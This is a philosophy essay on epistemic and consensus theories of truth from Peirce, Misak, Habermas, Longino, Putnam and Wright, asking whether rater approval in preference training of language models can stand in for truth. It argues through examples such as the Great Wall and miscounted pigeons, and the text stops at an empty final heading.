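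Stubbornness, institutions and taste are all human, so none of them has to change when our beliefs are wrong. Peirce wanted our beliefs to be determined "by nothing human, but by some external permanency", something on which our thinking has no effect. He called this the method of science. Lane stresses that he did not mean only the work of professional scientists. Anyone who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining uses the method, because she has an experience she does not control and reasons about what the world must be like to produce it. People who measure the width of the Great Wall and the distance to the Moon will get much the same figures whether or not they like the story about the astronaut.

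Lane reads Peirce's whole argument as a thought experiment about what a belief needs to stay settled, since nobody has ever relied on tenacity or authority alone. The failure of tenacity shows that other people must be able to share the belief. The failure of authority shows that nobody may simply decide what it is, and the failure of the a priori method shows that contact with the world must produce it.

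Jeff Kasser, another contributor to the symposium, finds this too easy. He says that authority will not settle every belief of every person, but neither will science. At best science would settle them, which does not mean that it will. People also give up true beliefs when they meet misleading evidence, sometimes for good reasons. If keeping opinion settled were the whole test, a thorough enough authority might pass it and science might fail. Peirce's case is stronger if it rests on correction. An authority can make a false belief last forever, but only by suppressing whatever would have exposed the mistake. Science is the only one of the four methods whose procedure includes exposing mistakes.

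### What endorsement needs in order to count

On this account, only endorsement that meets demanding conditions can amount to truth. It has to come from a community without limits, because no finite group has the final word. Peirce's community is unlimited because it excludes nobody who might bring a new observation or a better objection, and adding more people is not enough to meet that condition. Suppose that 70% of the whole population would pick the false answer about the Great Wall. The share among 100 raters estimates that figure with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the share among 10,000 raters with an error of about 0.46. As the number of raters grows, the estimate converges on 70% and the false answer's lead in the reward model converges on ln(7/3), so adding raters only gives a more precise measure of popular opinion.

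Endorsement also has to survive continued testing, preferably by independent methods. Peirce compared good reasoning to a cable, whose fibres can each be slender if they are numerous and closely connected. The physicists who measured the speed of light in different ways supplied separate fibres. If 70 raters all picked the false answer because they had heard the same story at school, their picks together add only about one fibre.

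Finally, the endorsement must remain open to revision. Peirce held that any of our beliefs could turn out to be wrong, a position called fallibilism, and his motto was that nobody should block the path of inquiry. Stump, in *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, treats this as the fundamental lesson of classical pragmatism. He adds that someone who sees no way to question a belief cannot conclude that nobody ever will. Together, these conditions explain why Peirce could say in 1908 that truth is not any actual satisfaction. At any date the community is finite, the testing is incomplete, and someone may still reopen the question.

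### Misak's version

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cheryl Misak, a leading interpreter of Peirce, holds that a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if we inquired into the matter as far as we fruitfully could. Her version avoids Peirce's talk of fate and ideal limits, which critics found metaphysical and impossible to verify. We don't have to describe a perfect final science, because we start from the standards and information we have now, and a true belief is one that would remain warranted however far we improved them.

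Misak offers this as an elucidation of truth, which describes what the concept does in practice, and not as a definition, which would state what all and only true claims have in common. In her view, the concept's main role is in assertion. Someone who asserts a claim takes on obligations to give reasons for it, to say what follows from it and to consider how people could check it. In a 2015 paper, Misak added that the speaker is betting that the claim will continue to stand up, while admitting that they may lose the bet.

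Stump doubts that the bet adds anything. If someone asks whether smoking really causes lung cancer, he thinks we should say yes, point to the many sound studies and stop there. To him, predicting that no further research will ever overturn them seems to deny that we could be wrong. But people bet on things they know are uncertain, and a fallibilist can too. The bet also helps explain what we would do if new research did overturn the studies. We would say that smoking had never caused lung cancer and withdraw our earlier assertion as a mistake. If we had claimed only that the evidence so far was good, we would have nothing to withdraw.

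Shields, in *Truth from the Agent Point of View*, raises a different objection. A belief that resists every doubt is as justified as a belief can be, but he does not think this makes it true. He imagines a "justification fetishist" who cares about being beyond criticism but not about being right. Most inquirers care about both. Misak can reply that once inquiry has gone as far as it fruitfully can, there would be no point in refusing to call a belief true if nobody could improve it. This is a fair reply about the ideal case, where it is hard to say what further check the objector wants. Under ordinary conditions, though, people often escape criticism without being right, or are right without escaping criticism. Training that rewards a model for answers in which raters find no fault resembles the fetishist's policy.

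Misak and Lane also disagree about correspondence. Misak thinks Peirce's account, at its best, does without the idea that true beliefs represent reality. Lane thinks Peirce kept this idea as his verbal definition of truth, and that in practice the definition amounts to survival under investigation. Howat asks what practical difference the word "represents" makes if survival already covers all the consequences. Lane answers that the word was never meant to add a consequence, since the two descriptions clarify the same idea in different ways. If Lane is right, Peirce gives little support to anyone who wants endorsement to replace fit with the facts, because investigators would endorse a true claim because of how things are.

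Misak's version does not support R1 as stated, because R1 is a claim about what truth is and she declines to make one. On her account, approval and truth are also different properties, which is the step in the endorsement objection that R1 was supposed to weaken. She insists that "true" has a role that "justified" cannot fill. If an assertion involved nothing more than the speaker's own good reasons, people with opposite opinions could both be entirely in order and would have nothing to settle. A defender of training can still use her account as a standard for judging ratings. A rater who marks an answer as accurate is committed to its holding up against evidence she has not seen. Whether her ratings meet that commitment has to be investigated, and Misak's account gives no assurance that they do.

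### The pigeons in St Mark's Square

What philosophers call lost facts or buried secrets cause trouble for all these versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the number of cakes on a tray at a party long ago. Another is the number of pigeons in St Mark's Square at noon on 1 March 1850. Nobody counted them, so no investigation that starts now would settle whether the number was odd or even. If truth is what investigators will agree on, neither answer is true.

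In 1878 Peirce anticipated the objection that some facts are lost for good. He called it unphilosophical to suppose that a clear question would go unanswered if people investigated it far enough, and asked who could be sure what we shall not know in a few hundred years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Catherine Legg's "Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth" (2014) for the view that Peirce is being consistent with his fallibilism here. If any belief may be wrong, so may the belief that a fact is lost for good. The history of science offers some support. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte said we could never know the chemistry of the stars, but within thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight.

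This is a good reason not to declare any particular question closed. But the objector needs only that some facts are lost, even if she can't say for certain which ones. Suppose there are 10,000 forgotten details like the number of pigeons, and that each has an independent 99.9% chance of coming to light one day. The chance that all of them do is 0.999 raised to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So Peirce's hope is reasonable for each question, even though it is very unlikely to come true for all of them.

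The move to "would" gives a better answer. Nobody counted the pigeons, but if careful people had stood in the square at noon with notebooks, they would have agreed on a number. Howat names buried secrets as one reason Peirce changed his formula, and says that the later version may extend to what *would have been*. This gives the right answer about the pigeons. But if the observers would have agreed on "odd", that is because there was an odd number of birds in front of them. The conditional is true because of the pigeons, which is what a correspondence theorist said in the first place.

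A smaller difficulty is that a person walking into the square to count the birds might have frightened one away and changed the answer. We therefore have to imagine observers who do not change the number, but we cannot describe them without mentioning the number that would be there in their absence. The logician Frederic Fitch found a more general problem for theories on which inquiry could discover every truth.

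Another option is to accept that there was no fact of the matter. According to Lane, Peirce came to think that reality itself has gaps. Lane's example is whether Cleopatra's eldest cousin enjoyed the taste of sheep's milk. Saying that there is no fact about this means, in practice, that no amount of investigation would settle it. A gap may be tolerable here, since the cousin perhaps never tried sheep's milk or never made up her mind. It is much harder to accept for the pigeons, since each bird was either in the square or not, except perhaps one on the edge, and every whole number is odd or even. A gap about the pigeons would also be odd because, at one minute past twelve, a witness with a good memory could still have worked out the answer. If the gap exists because nobody can do so now, then a fact about noon disappeared later, when the last trace of it did.

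Whether the pigeons are a problem for Misak depends on how strictly one reads her elucidation. If it means that every true claim would withstand doubt under inquiry, the pigeons are a counterexample, because neither "odd" nor "even" would withstand doubt, though one of them is true. If it describes only what speakers commit themselves to, the pigeons are not a counterexample. Anyone who asserts that the number was odd is making a bet without grounds, so nobody is entitled to assert it, which seems right. The objection fails on this reading because Misak is no longer offering a general account of which claims are true.

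A defender of training on approval may not be troubled if ideal inquirers would never endorse some truths, because her case depends more on the claim that whatever they would endorse is true. But a small change to the pigeon story threatens that claim as well. Suppose two clerks counted the birds, both missed one behind a column, and they agreed on 212 and wrote it in a ledger. If the ledger is the only surviving trace, investigators with unlimited time and complete freedom to criticise would have good reason to accept 212, and nothing would ever change their minds. On the version of R1 that considers inquiry starting from the evidence we have, it is then true that the number was even, although there were 213 pigeons in the square.

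Peirce's later formula can avoid this result, because people who had been there at noon could have looked behind the column. Raters cannot do that, however patient and well informed. Even the most careful rater would consult the ledger and approve the answer 212, so preference training would teach a model to give that answer.

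## Truth as agreement reached in free and open discussion: Habermas and Longino

Peirce dealt with the miscounted pigeons by imagining people better placed to see them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) concentrated on how people discuss the evidence they have. In lectures in 1971 and the 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"), he argued that to call a claim true is to say that everyone could come to agree with it in a discussion where only reasons count.

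Habermas had personal reasons to care how people come to agree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, his family adapted passively to the Nazi regime, he learned of its crimes from broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials, and he later found out that two of his university teachers had been active party members. His first major book (1962) described how critical discussion in coffee houses and journals gave way to public opinion that media owners could manufacture. Anyone who explains truth as agreement has to distinguish manufactured agreement from agreement that people reach by thinking a matter through.

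### What a speaker claims

Habermas started from what people do when they assert something. Suppose a neighbour leaves a note after a noisy party: "I'm sorry about the music. It stopped at one." He claims it is true that the music stopped at one. He also implies that a note is a fitting way to apologise and that he really is sorry. Habermas called these claims to truth, rightness and sincerity "validity claims". We judge the neighbour's sincerity mostly by what he does next. If someone challenges either of the other two claims, he is obliged to give reasons for it.

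Usually nobody challenges a claim. When somebody does, the speakers can stop relying on it and test it by argument, which Habermas called "discourse". Ueda (2020) states in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* that, on the resulting theory, a descriptive statement is true if and only if its claim to truth is justified in a discourse.

The 1971 lectures contain a fuller version, which *Realism After the Linguistic-Pragmatic Turn* (Calvet de Magalhães, 2003) quotes at length. There, a true statement must be grounded in experience, meaning that no contrary experience conflicts with it, and it must also hold up against all counterarguments and command the assent of every potential participant. Habermas thought the first condition supported the second by making it credible that everyone could agree. He then identified the truth condition of a statement with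 "the potential assent of all others". Because the assent is only potential, a claim can be true even if nobody has ever discussed it.

### The ideal speech situation

People also agree because they are frightened or tired, or because nobody has told them the objection. A consensus theory therefore needs a way to tell which agreements count. It can't choose the ones that arrive at the truth, because truth is what the theory is meant to explain. It can't rely on competent judges either, because we would have to agree on who is competent, and then ask whether that agreement was a good one. Habermas concluded that the test must be the form of the discussion. For him, an agreement is rational if the better argument alone could have produced it, which requires a discussion in which nothing else has any force. He called such a discussion the ideal speech situation. According to an account published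 by the Marxism Research Network, once someone questions a claim, we can tell a true consensus from a false one only if we can refer to such a situation.

Habermas reworded the conditions several times, but they come to roughly these:

- Everyone who is able to contribute may take part, and all participants have the same chance to speak.
- Anyone may question any assertion and introduce any assertion, and all have the same chance to offer interpretations and justifications. No assumption is permanently exempt.
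- Participants say what they really think, and deceive neither one another nor themselves.
- Nobody uses threats, rewards or rank to influence what the others say or accept, and the procedure itself has no pressure built into it.

Habermas argued that people who argue in earnest have to assume that their discussion meets these conditions well enough, though he did not suppose that real discussions meet them. Suppose a tour guide says he convinced his whole group that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon by sending the doubters back to the bus. He has misused the word "convinced". Habermas thought that a critic of the conditions also contradicts herself, because she relies on them when she offers arguments against them and hopes that others will freely accept these arguments. He called this a performative contradiction.

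The argument gives us good reason to think that no one can argue seriously while openly excluding or bullying people. But the consensus theory also requires that whatever people agreed on under these conditions would be true, and the argument doesn't support that.

### A fair discussion with poor evidence

Suppose that in 1930 twelve people meet in a village library to discuss whether someone on the Moon could see the Great Wall. They satisfy every condition on the list. One of them has doubts, and the others hear her out and help her look for evidence. The library's only relevant book is an encyclopaedia, which is right about 95% of such questions and lists the Wall as the only human work visible from the Moon. The doubter rightly accepts the better argument, and all twelve agree on something false.

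Other equally fair groups with equally good books would get about one such question in twenty wrong. A fair discussion helps people make good use of the evidence they have, but it doesn't improve that evidence. A bad discussion might even have done better here, because the village would have reached the right answer if a domineering retired surveyor had shouted everyone down.

Habermas could reply that the discussion among the twelve villagers left people out. His conditions require a discussion to include anyone who could make a relevant contribution, and in 1930 plenty of people knew the width of the Wall and the distance to the Moon. Much of the evidence on any question is in people's heads, so excluding people also excludes what they know. But this reply works only if somebody has the relevant knowledge, and nobody alive knows that the clerks in St Mark's Square missed a bird.

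On a plain reading, the condition about experience from the 1971 lectures doesn't rescue the theory either, because no villager has had an experience that conflicts with the claim about the Wall. If the condition were strengthened to cover experiences that anyone *would* have had, the claim would correctly fail, because a person standing on the Moon would look for the Wall and not see it. But what she would see depends on the Wall, the distance and her eyes, not on the villagers' discussion.

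R1 also requires that the participants have adequate evidence, but it is hard to say what "adequate" means. If evidence is adequate when it would satisfy reasonable people, the villagers had adequate evidence and were wrong. If it is adequate when it guarantees the right answer, the account of truth is circular, because it relies on the notion of a right answer. A defender might try "all the evidence that anyone could ever obtain", which does not mention truth. But no discussion could take in that much evidence, the participants could never know that they had all of it, and there may be almost no evidence to obtain about the pigeons. Davidson suspected in 1990 that anyone who spells out ideal conditions for justification will face the same choice. Either the conditions leave room for error, or they are so ideal that they lose the connection to human abilities that was the reason for explaining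 truth by justification.

The theory is also hard to use as a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that real discussions can rarely achieve full inclusion, equality and freedom from coercion, and that nobody can ever certify by observation that one has. To find out whether an agreement was rational, we would have to investigate the discussion that produced it and then agree on the result, which leads to the sort of regress Habermas had looked to the form of a discussion to avoid. We can look for obvious exclusions, suppressed arguments or manipulation, and trust the outcome for the time being if we find none. That is sensible advice about when to believe a group, and it allows that the group may be wrong.

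### Why Habermas gave the theory up

Habermas saw the difficulties early, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he never allowed "Wahrheitstheorien" to appear in English. He continued to speak of the ideal speech situation into the 1990s, but came to think the phrase misleading because it suggested an actual state of affairs that real discussions should match or approach. He preferred to speak of assumptions that people cannot avoid making when they argue.

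Habermas sets out his considered view of truth in *Wahrheit und Rechtfertigung* (1999; English translation *Truth and Justification*, 2003). His main reason for giving up the consensus theory was that, like other theories that equate truth with ideal justification, it neglects the fact that even a well-justified belief can be false. Suppose a surveyor writes to the villagers and explains how narrow the Wall is. They lose their justification for believing that it could be seen from the Moon, and they will say that the belief was false all along. Improving the discussion does not remove this difference between truth and justification, unless we stipulate that no new argument could ever turn up.

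Habermas came to hold that truth "transcends justification". Rorty, reviewing *Truth and Justification* in 2003, quotes him as wanting "a justification-transcendent standard for orienting ourselves by context-independent truth-claims" and demanding a concept of truth that "connects the result of successful justification with something in the objective world". His earlier consensus theory lacked this connection because it compared the result of one discussion only with the result of a better one.

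Habermas replaced it with what he called "pragmatic epistemological realism". On this view, a claim is true because of how things are in the objective world, not because people agree on it. He still rejected the idea that we can check a sentence against the bare facts, since we can describe the facts only in some language or other, and he looked instead at how people act. People who cross a bridge every day simply rely on it, without treating "it will hold" as a hypothesis they have justified to one another. If the bridge starts to creak, their certainty becomes a claim that someone has to defend, and engineers inspect the bridge and argue about it. If the engineers settle the question, people go back to relying on the bridge.

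Truth matters at both stages. People on the bridge rely without reservation on its being safe, not on its being safe according to the best available arguments. The engineers know that their best arguments may turn out to be wrong. Habermas thought we could not give up the idea of a single world that is the same for everyone, because too much of what we do together depends on it. In an essay on Rorty that he included in the German edition, he wrote that "everyday practices that must not fall apart" are at stake.

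The account works better for beliefs about bridges than for beliefs about the view from the Moon. If a bridge cannot bear the load, the people who trust it will sooner or later find out. Nothing similar corrects the villagers' belief about the Wall, and James's appeal to the long run had the same problem. Habermas can still call the belief false, since he no longer needs anyone to discover the mistake, but he has less to say about how the villagers might discover it.

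Commentators have raised other doubts about Habermas's new position. Ueda argues that he still characterises truth through the justifications people give one another, and that his later view relies on reliabilism, which counts a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Italia, in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Habermas' Pragmatic Realism*, sees problems in how Habermas treats objectivity and proposes that objectivity comes in degrees. Rorty, by contrast, thought Habermas should have given up context-independent truth altogether. Ueda's reading is the most useful for defending training on approval, because it makes the defence depend on the factual question of whether the process by which raters arrive at their approval usually leads to true answers.

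Habermas kept ideal agreement as the standard for moral rightness. In morality, he wrote, we lack "the ontological connotation of reference to things about which we can state facts". On his account, a rule that parties in the building must end by eleven is valid if everyone it affects could accept its foreseeable consequences without coercion, and no fact about the building, comparable to the width of the Wall, could show that they are all wrong. His name is now associated with this side of his work, for instance in the "Habermas Machine", a language-model system that drafts statements for groups to agree on. But anyone who cites him in support of R1 has to cite either a theory of truth that he withdrew or a theory of moral rules.

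### Longino's four requirements

Even if agreement does not make a claim true, some agreements deserve more trust than others. The American philosopher of science Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), asked what a community must be like for its consensus "to qualify as knowledge". She became interested in communities because of a problem about evidence. She thought that observations are the best grounds we have for accepting a theory, but that they count as evidence only in combination with background assumptions. The same observations can therefore support different conclusions for people with different assumptions.

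The villagers' discussion shows why Longino wanted criticism from different points of view. The villagers knew that the Wall runs for thousands of kilometres, and they took this as evidence that it must be visible from far away. It is evidence only if length makes things visible at a distance. A boy who flies kites could have told them that it does not, since a very long string disappears from sight within a short walk. But all twelve villagers shared the assumption, so nobody noticed it, and they could have discussed the encyclopaedia all night without raising the point. Longino worried about any assumption that dominates a community "by virtue of its commonality or invisibility", since such assumptions are the hardest for members to find on their own.

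Longino set out four requirements. The first is that a community must have publicly recognised places where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. Lee and Schunn give journals and conferences as examples. The second is uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs must change over time in response to criticism. If journals printed objections but the profession ignored them, the community would meet only the first requirement.

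The community also needs public standards by which anyone can judge its theories and practices. Critics make their objections relevant to the community's goals by appealing to these standards, and the community doesn't have to answer every objection. An astronomer, for example, need not reply to someone who objects to a theory because it is depressing. People can criticize any of the standards too, but only while holding others fixed for the time being.

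Finally, there must be equality of intellectual authority. Consensus must come from a dialogue that includes all the relevant perspectives, not from money or political power. Longino clarified in 1996 that this does not give everyone equal authority on every matter. She later called it "tempered" equality in *The Fate of Knowledge*, as does Rolin (2021) in listing the four norms. Lee and Schunn explain that the tempering takes account of intellectual capacity and education. The surveyor's word on the width of the Wall can therefore count for more than the boy's, but she may not dismiss his point about the kite string just because he is a boy.

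Longino's requirements have much in common with Habermas's conditions, but differ mainly in describing institutions that could exist and that we could inspect. We can find out whether a profession has journals, whether its members have ever changed their minds, and who pays for its conferences. Her requirements also leave room for expertise, whereas Habermas's ideal speech situation gives every participant the same chances to contribute and relies on argument to settle the rest.

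Longino did not offer these requirements as a definition of truth. Her 1996 paper is mainly about whether qualities that scientists value in a theory, such as simplicity and breadth of scope, are "conducing to the truth". She doubts that they are, at least in every context. The question would hardly make sense if a true theory were just one that satisfied a community's standards. She also describes two sets of standards. The first, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, consists of accuracy, consistency, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. The second, which she gathered from feminist writing on science, shares only agreement with observation, and adds novelty, a variety of basic kinds of thing, and usefulness for human needs. Two communities might satisfy all four requirements, adopt different standards from these lists, and accept theories that contradict each other. If consensus made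 theories true, both would be true. In *The Fate of Knowledge* she added that what a community accepts must also conform to its object to count as knowledge, and a community's agreement cannot make a theory conform to its object.

Longino's critics have mostly asked whether her requirements secure even objectivity. Justin Biddle argued that they presuppose people who are completely open to criticism, and that such people could criticise their own beliefs without a community. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even completely open people need others if criticism is to keep them objective. The kite string example seems to support Eigi. Each villager could be willing to give up any assumption that was criticised and still never think to criticise this one.

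Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, raises a more serious objection. She argues that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement between people about standards that depend on their context. If so, its reason for wanting a diverse community is political, although Longino had promised one that concerned knowledge. Longino can point to the demand that theories agree with observation, which nearly all communities share and which does not depend on their members' preferences. But this demand comes from her empiricism, not from the four requirements. Suppose the village sets up a society to answer visitors' questions. It holds open meetings, its members change their minds when someone makes a good point, its published rule is that a good answer agrees with the travel books, and everybody gets a respectful hearing, including the boy with the kite. Unless its standards also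 require someone to ask how wide the Wall is, the society could go on telling visitors that the Wall is visible from the Moon.

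## Truth as acceptability under ideal conditions: Putnam and Wright

Habermas gave up explaining truth as agreement because even a well-justified belief can be false. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) tried to allow for this in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He proposed that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for finding out, though he later abandoned this theory. R1 is closer to Putnam's proposal than to anything in Peirce or Habermas, so the objections that led philosophers to drop or amend the proposal also apply to R1.

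### Justification, but not here and now

Putnam argued against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that a theory could pass every test we might devise, meet all our standards for a good theory, and still be false. He thought this made no sense. He doubted that anyone could explain how our words refer to things in a world so detached from whatever we might find out about it. But he did not equate truth with what people have good reason to believe at a given time. The villagers who consulted their encyclopaedia in 1930 had good reason to believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but they were wrong.

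Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, follows Putnam's changes of mind and quotes the two ideas Putnam considered central. The first is that truth is "independent of justification here and now, but not independent of all justification". The second is that truth is stable, so ideal conditions would never justify both a statement and its negation. Putnam compared ideal conditions to the absence of friction, which nobody achieves but physicists still find useful to think about. He added that we cannot be absolutely certain of having come sufficiently close to ideal conditions.

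This last admission is a problem for R2. An engineer can measure the friction of a real surface and calculate how far it is from the ideal, but nobody has a comparable instrument for raters. Anyone who claims that raters' approval approximates ideal endorsement therefore needs another way to estimate the distance.

In 1990 Putnam denied that he had ever meant a single perfect situation from which people could judge every question, as many readers had thought. Some statements can be verified only by failing to verify others, so no single situation could be best for judging them all. To judge whether there was a chair in his study, he would need to be in the study with the lights on and look. He would also need good eyesight and a clear head, and not to be drugged or hypnotised. He called this a very good situation for judging that statement, and suggested that we could do without the word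 "ideal". A very good situation for judging whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would be different. It might involve standing on the Moon while China was in clear daylight or, more easily, having reliable measurements and an hour to work with them.

### Which conditions are good enough?

Putnam's list of conditions for judging the chair ends with "and so forth", and his theory depends on how we complete the list. The obvious ways to complete it lead to the choice Davidson described. If we use only the standards we already have, the villagers met them and were still wrong. If good conditions are whatever it takes to be right, the theory is circular, and Wright points out that even the most extreme realist can then accept it.

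Putnam could not consistently appeal instead to someone outside all our ways of checking, who compares our verdicts with the facts and certifies which conditions are good. He had denied that anyone could make sense of such a position, and his theory was supposed to do without it.

Putnam later saw part of this difficulty himself. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1994, he observed that if it is mysterious how our words refer to chairs, it is equally mysterious how they refer to situations good enough for judging chairs. His theory therefore could not solve the problem that had led him to it. According to *Putnam’s Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018), he seems to have dated his change of mind to a conference in St Andrews in 1990.

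Putnam's Dewey Lectures use the case of Lizzie Borden, whom an American jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. She may have done it, though nobody can now establish that she did. If she did, he wrote, what makes the accusation true is "simply that Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". He thought a truth that nobody can recognise was no more mysterious than the fact that some killers are never caught.

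Wright thinks that Putnam gave up more than he needed to. Someone who was in the house at the time would have been well enough placed to judge the accusation. We were born too late to be there, but we understand perfectly well what being there would have involved. Wright would specify good conditions by building on this ordinary understanding and adding new sources of error as science identifies them. He admits that this is vague, but it shows that someone who ties truth to good conditions need not say that we can always be in them.

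### Plantinga's argument

In 1982, the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga found a problem that does not depend on how anyone specifies the ideal conditions. Let Q be the statement that conditions are ideal. The theory is that a statement p is true if and only if people would accept p if Q obtained. If this explains what truth is, it has to hold for every statement and in every possible situation. It therefore also has to hold for statements about Q. Plantinga put Q itself in place of p. The argument is a little easier to follow with "Q does not obtain", which resembles a statement that Wright uses:

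1. Necessarily, p is true if and only if people would accept p if Q obtained.
2. So "Q does not obtain" is true if and only if people would accept "Q does not obtain" if Q obtained.
3. Suppose that Q obtained and people accepted "Q does not obtain". By step 1, whatever people accept when Q obtains is true, so Q would not obtain. This contradicts the supposition.
4. So if Q obtained, people would not accept "Q does not obtain".
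5. So, by step 2, "Q does not obtain" is not true.
6. So Q obtains.

The theory of truth alone, without any observation, implies that conditions for inquiry are already ideal. A defender of preference training might welcome this conclusion about her raters, but the same argument shows that conditions were ideal in the village library too.

The move from step 4 to step 5 assumes that ideal conditions are possible. Putnam's defender could deny this, since Putnam said that we cannot attain them. But logicians usually count a conditional with an impossible antecedent as true. People would then accept every statement if Q obtained, so the theory implies that every statement is true, including both that the Wall is visible from the Moon and that it is not. If we count all such conditionals as false instead, the theory implies that no statement is true. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism,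 Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, find it more plausible to count some of them as true and others as false. The defender could adopt this view, but she would then have to explain which ones are true.

Plantinga did not think his argument refuted the theory. Since the theory is supposed to hold necessarily, he argued that ideal conditions must also obtain necessarily. Those conditions include a judge, who cannot be human because human beings might never have existed. exapologist (2009), a philosophy blog, quotes the end of his address, where he says that people can sensibly hold that truth depends on mind "by being theists."

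Brogaard and Salerno object that Plantinga needs one set of conditions that is ideal for judging every statement. Putnam said in 1990 that each statement has its own good conditions. If so, step 2 does not follow, because the conditions for judging p may not be the conditions for judging whether those conditions obtain. Wright doubts that this reply is enough, because someone in the study with the lights on and a clear head seems very well placed to judge whether those conditions obtain.

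Brogaard and Salerno also point out that the conditions do not have to match. The argument works for any statement that must be true whenever conditions are good for judging it. One such statement is "at some time there is a clear-headed thinker", because good conditions for judging it include a clear-headed person to judge it. Since the statement is true in those conditions, the theory implies that people in them would accept it. And since people would accept it if conditions were good, the theory implies that it is true. The definition of truth therefore implies that the universe could not have lacked thinkers.

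The underlying mistake, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy, is to equate how things are with what would happen in other circumstances, when the change of circumstances might affect the things themselves. Suppose there were 213 birds before the observer came and frightened away a pigeon. She would count 212 and accept that the number was even. The theory therefore implies that the number was even when nobody was there.

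### The repair, and why it leaves the raters out

Wright finds a repair by considering an omniscient being. It seems obvious that the true statements are exactly those that such a being would believe. But suppose we put this as "p is true if and only if an omniscient being would believe p if there were one". This has the same form as Putnam's theory, and Plantinga's reasoning would prove that an omniscient being exists. Wright remarks that Plantinga might welcome the result, but surely not by this route. What we should say is that *if* there were an omniscient being, it would believe whatever was then true. The same correction to Putnam's theory gives:

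If Q obtained, p would be true if and only if people accepted p.

Plantinga's argument does not work against this principle. If Q obtained, "Q does not obtain" would be false and people would not accept it, as we should expect, but nothing follows about whether Q obtains. The principle also gives the right result for the pigeons. If observers had come, there would have been 212 birds and the observers would have accepted that number.

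But the principle has no consequences for how many birds were in the square when nobody was there. It applies only when conditions are good, and for raters they usually aren't. Suppose a rater with three minutes and no reference books picks the answer that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. According to the principle, if she had been in good conditions, she would have accepted that answer if and only if it were true. Nothing follows about whether the answer she picked is true or how close she came to the truth.

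A defender can connect the two situations by adding that better conditions for the rater would not change whether the Wall is visible from the Moon, so the answer she would accept in good conditions is also the one that is true now. The added premise is clearly correct, but we believe it because the Wall would be equally narrow whatever raters did. The defender therefore has to rely on a fact about the Wall that does not depend on anyone's endorsement. This is easy for a correspondence theorist to accept, but more awkward for someone who wants to explain truth in terms of endorsement. The premise may also fail for matters that people's judgments help to settle, perhaps including politeness.

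Wright accepts that the repaired principle is not an analysis of truth. He thinks it still captures what Putnam cared about most, because it rules out the possibility that people in good conditions would accept a false theory. But R1 is meant to explain the truth of everything raters are asked about, and the repaired principle is not.

### Starting from an ordinary warrant

Putnam idealised the conditions and asked what people would then accept. Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, thinks this idealises justification in the wrong direction. He starts with the warrant people get from ordinary careful investigation and asks whether it would last. A statement is superassertible if somebody has or could get a warrant for it, and some such warrant would survive however closely people examined its origins and however much they added to or improved the information.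 This definition requires only that we understand what it is for one body of information to improve on another, without assuming a final stage of inquiry or perfect conditions.

Three of the 30 raters who picked the correct answer about the Wall did so for different reasons. One compared the Wall's width with the distance to the Moon, another had heard an astronaut say that it could not be seen from there, and the third preferred the shorter answer. The first rater has a warrant that would survive any amount of checking. The second has one that would probably survive too, but the third has no warrant for the claim.

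Among the 70 who picked the false answer, some may have learned it from a teacher they had good reason to trust. They have a warrant, but they would lose it if they did the arithmetic. On Wright's account, a rater's approval therefore counts only if she has a warrant for the claim, and it matters whether that warrant would last, not how many people agree with her. "The Wall is not visible from the Moon" would be superassertible even if 99 raters out of 100 rejected it. Ratings usually record only which answer a rater picked, so developers cannot tell from them which picks were backed by a warrant that would last.

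Wright asks whether superassertibility could be what truth is. Any property that deserves the name of truth has to belong to the statement that the Wall is narrow if and only if the Wall is narrow. He argues that someone with a warrant for a claim also has a warrant for thinking it superassertible. His argument relies on three assumptions about warrants:

- A warrant has no "sell-by date". It lasts until its owner learns something that counts against it.
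- Anyone with a warrant for a claim may expect sound investigation to support it.
- A firm promise of a future warrant for something we have no reason to doubt is already a warrant.

Suppose the surveyor has a warrant today for her figure for the width of the Wall. She may expect the next sound evidence to support the figure, and so expect still to have a warrant then. She may expect the same of the evidence after that, and so on, however many discoveries follow. If the argument works, nobody can sensibly say "this is well supported, but I have no idea whether it would hold up". But the argument concerns what people with a warrant are entitled to expect, and those expectations may turn out wrong. The villagers, for example, were entitled to expect that further inquiry would support their encyclopaedia.

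Wright therefore thinks superassertibility can serve as truth only in subjects where nothing could be true without somebody being able to recognise it, such as what is funny. In other subjects, a claim may be true even if nobody could ever have warrant for it. He also notes that a superassertible claim may have only weak evidence. If one careless diary is the only record of a village dance, and no other evidence will ever turn up, its account of the dance may be superassertible.

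Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, argues that truth and superassertibility can always diverge. A correct description of the matter inside a black hole, for example, would be true but not superassertible, because no information about the matter can get out. Philosophers have also imagined a brain kept alive in a vat and fed the experiences of a normal life. Its false beliefs would be superassertible because all its evidence would support them, though Hoffmann concedes that it is unclear whether such a brain could have those beliefs. Others have replied that we can imagine these cases only because we already assume that truth is independent of evidence.

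The clerks' ledger is an easier case, because clerks do miscount. If "added information" means what anyone could collect from now on, their figure of 212 is superassertible and false. If it includes what someone in the square could have seen, the figure is not superassertible. Peirce's later formula avoids the problem in the same way, and this reply helps a rater no more than his did.

### Truths that nobody checks

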